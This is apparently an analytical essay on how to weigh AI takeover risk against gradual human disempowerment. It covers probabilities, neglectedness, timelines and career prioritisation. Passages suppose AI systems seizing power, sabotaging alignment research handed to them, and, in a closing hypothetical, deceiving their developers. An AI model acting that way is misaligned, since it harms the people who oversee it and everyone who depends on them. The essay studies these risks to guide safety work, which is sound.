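Two people who agree on every date and on the speed of the takeoff can still rank the dangers differently if they disagree about the odds of alignment, for example because one trusts AI companies to put effort into safety and the other doesn't. Suppose, as in the small model, that gradual disempowerment has a 30% chance of finishing if nothing interrupts it. It is then four times as likely as takeover if takeover has a 7% chance, the low end of Greenblatt's range, and at most a tenth as likely if takeover has a 75% chance, the high end.

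Greenblatt would not accept the 30%, because he expects aligned AI to warn people before they lose power. If the figure were 5%, gradual disempowerment would be less than 5% likely even in the future where takeover risk is 7%, so takeover would still rank higher. His ranking therefore also depends on what he thinks happens after alignment succeeds.

One of the paper's defenders in the online discussion attributed this disagreement to different views of how well today's institutions work and how decisive competition will be. The defender saw corruption, coercion and coordination failures everywhere and expected AI to make them worse. A critic asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is that hard. Neither was arguing about takeoff speed. The participant who put 40% on disempowerment or concentrated power shared the defender's pessimism, and pointed out that governments have done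 too little about climate change despite detailed scientific warnings.

People also disagree about whether alignment simply works or fails. In an exchange with Yudkowsky some years ago, Kulveit said that Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between weak systems that can't kill anyone and strong ones that will by default. Kulveit thought things were mostly continuous, so people might notice a problem and slow down before it was too late. Someone in the later discussion of the paper explained its argument in these terms. If alignment improves bit by bit, humans may have to stay involved for decades, and AI systems could seem well aligned while their flaws show up only over a long period. That gives gradual disempowerment time to happen. If alignment instead fails all at once, as Yudkowsky expects, takeover happens first.

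Another participant answered that continuous progress in alignment could still be very fast, taking months or a few years. The speed that matters here is that of alignment research, which may differ from the speed at which AI becomes more capable.

People rank the two risks differently partly because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Duvenaud said that his 70–80% would fall to perhaps 5–10% if he thought that a future full of successful, intelligent competitors was valuable in itself. Most of his estimate therefore comes from futures in which competitors he doesn't value replace humans, and someone who did value them could agree with nearly all his predictions but report a much lower risk. The number of deaths also matters. Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. Gradual disempowerment might kill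 nobody for decades, so people who care most about deaths in the near future have a reason to rank takeover first even if it is less likely.

The period a forecast covers can also change the ranking. Christiano spoke about the next three years, while Duvenaud spoke about the rest of the century. In the small model's slow takeoff, the chance of a takeover within three years is about 7%, and gradual disempowerment cannot finish in that time because it takes ten years. Takeover therefore ranks first over three years, although gradual disempowerment ranks slightly ahead over ten.

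Finally, people may favour whichever danger is more convenient for them to believe in. One participant in a forum discussion worried that people who work at AI companies will find gradual disempowerment more comfortable to believe in than the idea that their company's product might seize power, and noted that Sam Altman had used a preference for slow takeoffs to justify building AI sooner. Another replied that gradual disempowerment is not especially convenient for justifying ordinary work at an AI company, and the first answered that it is still much more convenient than takeover. Neither had evidence about how people chose their views.

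## From the likelier risk to the more urgent work

Even if a fast takeoff would bring AI takeover first, someone choosing a career or giving away money needs to know how much their contribution would lower each risk. A smaller risk may deserve more work than a larger one if extra work would reduce it more.

In the small model's fast takeoff, takeover had a probability of 0.50 and gradual disempowerment 0.15. Suppose a year of work by one team can achieve either a 0.2% relative cut in the takeover risk or a 1% relative cut in the disempowerment risk. The team would then lower the probability of takeover by 0.0010 or that of disempowerment by 0.0015, so it would reduce risk by 50% more by working on the less likely danger. Takeover work would match this only if a year of it cut the takeover risk by 0.3%.

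The example shows that someone could accept every premise of the takeover-first argument and still choose to work on disempowerment. Nobody has measured these percentages, so the example isn't a basis for choosing which risk to work on.

### Why one risk might respond better than the other

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can accomplish the most there. The takeover-first argument is mainly relevant to how big each problem is.

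*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow. Neglect matters a great deal on this definition, because a few people can double the resources of a tiny field.

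Suppose 1,000 people work on takeover and 20 on gradual disempowerment. Doubling the takeover field would cut the risk of takeover by 20%, while doubling the disempowerment field would cut its risk by only 2%. If every doubling has the same effect, one more person working on takeover lowers its probability by about 0.00014, and one more working on disempowerment lowers its probability by about 0.00021. In this example, disempowerment is ten times harder to reduce and less than a third as likely, but a new recruit still does more good there. The advantage disappears once the smaller field has about 30 people, so these numbers support moving only about ten people from takeover to disempowerment.

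Preventing one danger can also leave people exposed to the other. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought published as a rough research note, values takeover work by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover. In the small model, gradual disempowerment has a 30% chance of running to completion if nothing interrupts it. So when the team in the first example prevents takeovers in 0.0010 of futures, people escape both dangers in only 0.0007 of futures.

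The same reasoning counts against disempowerment work if takeover is very likely. A pessimist about alignment might put the chance of takeover at 95%, and should then put disempowerment at about 1.5%. On those estimates, the team's year would gain 0.00015 if spent on disempowerment and about 0.0013 if spent on takeover. People this pessimistic can almost safely infer that the likelier risk is also the more urgent one to work on, because disempowerment would have to be about nine times as responsive to work as in the example for the gains to be equal.

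### The case for leaving disempowerment until later

Davidson argues for working on takeover first because work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time people can see that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is under way, it may be too late to respond, and powerful systems or people will be resisting them. Gradual disempowerment would happen in view. Once it had begun, people would understand it much better and could respond more effectively than anyone can today. They could also use powerful AI to help, as long as the AI was only mildly misaligned and didn't sabotage the work. If every human were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to fix the problem.

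Putting work off is often sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly argues for early preparation, but it gives drug discovery as an example of work that can wait. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs much faster, a chemist who searches by hand today helps patients only during the short period before the AI arrives.

The commenter who would have only 1% to 10% of the AI safety community work on gradual disempowerment, and the rest prepare for a sudden takeover, draws a similar contrast. In this view, society at large would live through gradual disempowerment for years and could work on it then. The commenter grants that starting early is better, but points out that this is also true of poverty and world peace.

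The same argument appeared in another discussion, with a historical analogy. Imagine a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of about 2020, and had $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation. People in 2020 could see these problems and still couldn't fix them, so it is hard to believe that the small group would have done so 30 years earlier. The analogy is a problem for people who work on disempowerment, because they usually say that people will see it coming and fail to agree on a remedy. If so, early warning might help very little. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

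The analogy also has a more hopeful reading. In 1990 there were no social media companies to lobby against a law on social media, so the right law would have been much easier to pass. The group's main difficulty would have been knowing which law to ask for.

Someone who takes disempowerment seriously could also arrive at a share of 1% to 10%, though the commenter gave no calculation for it. If every doubling of a field has the same effect, the best division of workers is in proportion to each danger's probability multiplied by its solvability. With probabilities of 0.50 for takeover and 0.15 for disempowerment, and equal solvability, disempowerment would get 23%. Its share would be 10% if it were a little over a third as solvable as takeover, and 1% if it were about a thirtieth as solvable. In the example with 1,000 people working on takeover, the best share is about 3%. The actual share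 of people working on disempowerment may be below even the 1% to 10% range.

### What waiting would cost

Waiting works only if people can still act once the harm is visible. 80,000 Hours warns that people who start to lose power may become less and less able to influence what happens next. In the imaginary country, citizens would have the clearest evidence of the problem at about the time the government no longer needed their taxes or had to listen to them.

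They would also have to want to act, and here Davidson raises a good objection to his own view. When he tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he noted that the people in charge might not expect to die. They would lose their say over how humanity's resources are eventually used, which may not trouble them enough to give up an advantage now. So his point about strong incentives applies best to the most extreme version of the danger, which he also thinks is the least plausible.

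Davidson's plan to respond later depends on somebody noticing that humans are losing influence, and that requires some work now. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of how much influence humans and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics. Such measures are far more useful with a record from before the change began. If nobody counts how many tax decisions human officials make on their own today, nobody will be able to show in ten years how far the number has fallen. The work may also take little time. One of Kulveit's co-authors, who published a list of projects a few months after the paper, thought a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

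Other remedies are slow for reasons that better AI might not remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse say new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be there when it ends. They will have to rely largely on what they already know.

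Some decisions are also urgent. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies become. This matters for gradual disempowerment as well as takeover, since a government with automated forces has fewer soldiers who might refuse an order. Early rules can last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood practically unchanged for nearly 60 years.

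Some bargains are also possible only while no one knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, but a country that had already won would have no reason to sign. Similarly, voters can demand a permanent legal share in the profits of AI while the state still depends on income tax. They will have much less to bargain with once its revenue comes from elsewhere.

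A related worry is that AI might cause a problem before it is good enough to help solve it. For example, it might damage public debate before anyone can use it to govern its effects on that debate. If people came to believe in the meantime that handing over power quickly was admirable, they might not ask a later, wiser system how to stop.

These replies show that some work on disempowerment can't wait, which undermines the idea that people can leave everything except alignment until later. They don't show that this work should come before work on takeover, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also count among the challenges that could arrive before superintelligence can help.

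Duvenaud thinks that how effort is divided between the two dangers may not matter much. They call for partly different skills, so a person who joins one field isn't always someone the other would have gained. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology or political science may be particularly useful on disempowerment. A political scientist who could contribute only a little to alignment research doesn't need to settle which danger is larger before choosing a field. Duvenaud also suggests that disempowerment may be an extension of the alignment problem, since AI systems aligned with a person or an organisation would at some point start working on disempowerment for them. If so, alignment research helps with both dangers.

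Work on disempowerment might also backfire. The same co-author wants developers to build tools that make people working with AI more capable than AI alone, to delay the day when people become redundant. A sceptic replied that making AI more useful to people would also attract more investment in AI, and that any delay would be minor. If the sceptic is right, such tools could have almost no effect, or could even make people redundant sooner.

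### Short timelines are a separate problem from a fast takeoff

The lack of time to reform institutions, which people often attribute to a fast takeoff, may have more to do with their timelines. For example, a law that keeps humans in charge of important public decisions might take six years to pass and enforce.

| | Takeoff lasts three months | Takeoff lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts in two years | The law arrives almost four years after takeoff has ended | The law arrives four years into the takeoff |
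| Takeoff starts in 12 years | The law has been in force for six years | The law has been in force for six years |

If timelines are short, the law will come late at any takeoff speed, though it could still do some good in a slow takeoff. If timelines are long, it will be in place in time even for a three-month takeoff. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff in the late 2030s therefore has more reason to work on this law than someone who expects a slow one to start in 2028.

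Forethought compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Reaching out to school and college students is worth much less if the date is 2027, because few of them would have finished their training. Supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach influential ones, is also worth much less, as is building up AI safety research in China. Short timelines most increase the value of detailed plans that use existing safety techniques.

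The note concludes that efforts to prevent takeover probably matter most if full automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, people who can do the research themselves have the most influence if automation comes sooner, and funders if it comes later, because it takes time to turn money into trained researchers and new organisations. Efforts to improve futures without a takeover, which would include most work on disempowerment, probably matter most if automation is more than ten years away.

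Part of the reason is that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has been growing by 10% to 25% a year, according to the note. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Governments and other funders would also have longer to notice the problem, so there might be less left for the community to do.

The note also estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because very early automation makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Preventing a takeover therefore does less good in a 2027 scenario, where the risk would have to fall by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to match the value of a one-point reduction in a 2035 scenario. The estimate rests on contestable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence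 over it.

Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, for two reasons. First, if AI is hard to improve, both reaching full automation and going beyond it will take longer. Second, companies will probably automate the fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, before the slower ones that involve designing and manufacturing chips, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower loops. This doesn't contradict the compute overhang argument, which concerns a deliberate pause, whereas Forethought is asking what a late arrival would suggest about how hard AI is to improve.

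Short timelines may do less harm to research than to work on institutions. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand even a hopelessly incomplete line of alignment research to future AI researchers, and so rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. An unfinished theory of how to keep a government responsive to its citizens might also be useful. A half-negotiated treaty would be much less useful, because an AI can't supply the other country's consent. Handing over research also requires an AI that won't sabotage it, which nobody can assume if takeover is a real possibility.

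### Working on the futures where effort counts most

People who plan their work around AI risk often give more weight to futures where they could make a difference. The idea is to multiply the probability of each future by how much the work would achieve there.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of a fast takeoff and a 20% chance of a slow one. A project designed for a fast takeoff would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.0001 if one happened, because there would be so little time to use the results. A project designed for a slow takeoff would lower it by 0.0006 if one happened, because institutions would have warning and researchers could test their ideas on increasingly capable systems. Weighted by probability, the fast-takeoff project lowers the risk by 0.00008 and the slow-takeoff project by 0.00012. So this person should prepare for a slow takeoff, even though they think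 a fast one is much more likely.

This could justify working on gradual disempowerment while expecting a fast takeoff, or working on takeover while expecting a slow one. A fast takeoff might be more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, which would leave more risk to remove. One writer who applied the method to career choices counted futures before 2029 three times as heavily as those between 2029 and 2036, and later ones a third as heavily as that middle group. That makes an hour of work nine times as valuable in the earliest futures as in the latest. The writer admitted that the multipliers could be totally wrong.

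The method is also easy to abuse, since a person can always imagine a future in which their favourite project would work. Suppose a project on disempowerment helps only if takeoff is slow (a 20% chance), governments cooperate (30%) and AI stays partly aligned for years (30%). If these are independent, the project helps in fewer than 2% of futures, and its effect in those futures has to be more than 50 times as large to match a project that helps in every future. People who make these assumptions one at a time may not notice how few futures are left.

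Another forum writer prefers to prepare for short timelines, partly because in their experience that work usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while the reverse is less often true. This favours techniques for monitoring and controlling AI systems, which would also be necessary in a slow takeoff. It is a weaker argument against measuring human influence, since those measurements would be useful at any speed if someone started early.

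People already disagreed about how much depends on takeoff speed when GPT-3 was the leading language model. In a forum discussion at the time, one participant wrote that if a fast takeoff was plausible at all, it was "by far the most important crux in prioritization within AI safety." The participant did not find a fast takeoff plausible, and expected weaker systems to cause visible damage before anything irreversible happened. The question still seemed important because a substantial share of the field's resources appeared to depend on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's arguments for a fast takeoff, although the institute might have favoured the same research in a slow one.

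The remark is about how to prevent a takeover. If people will get warnings, they can experiment on existing systems and learn from the failures, but if they won't, they need methods that work the first time. The choice between these approaches depends heavily on takeoff speed. Takeoff speed matters less for choosing whether to work on takeover or gradual disempowerment, because that choice also depends on how solvable and neglected each problem is and on how soon takeoff will start.

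The other participant in that discussion was more worried about what a belief in slow takeoff might lead companies to do. They imagined a company called OpenSoft with a new system the size of a human brain, impressive but prone to silly mistakes. Critics warn that it may already be deceiving its developers and be able to take over. OpenSoft replies that any problem will be small, because progress is gradual and nobody has seen a serious warning yet, and it releases the system. Both participants thought a decision like this was likely. The one who doubted fast takeoffs said they would probably make similar arguments themselves, but allowed that the size of the possible loss might be a reason for more caution.
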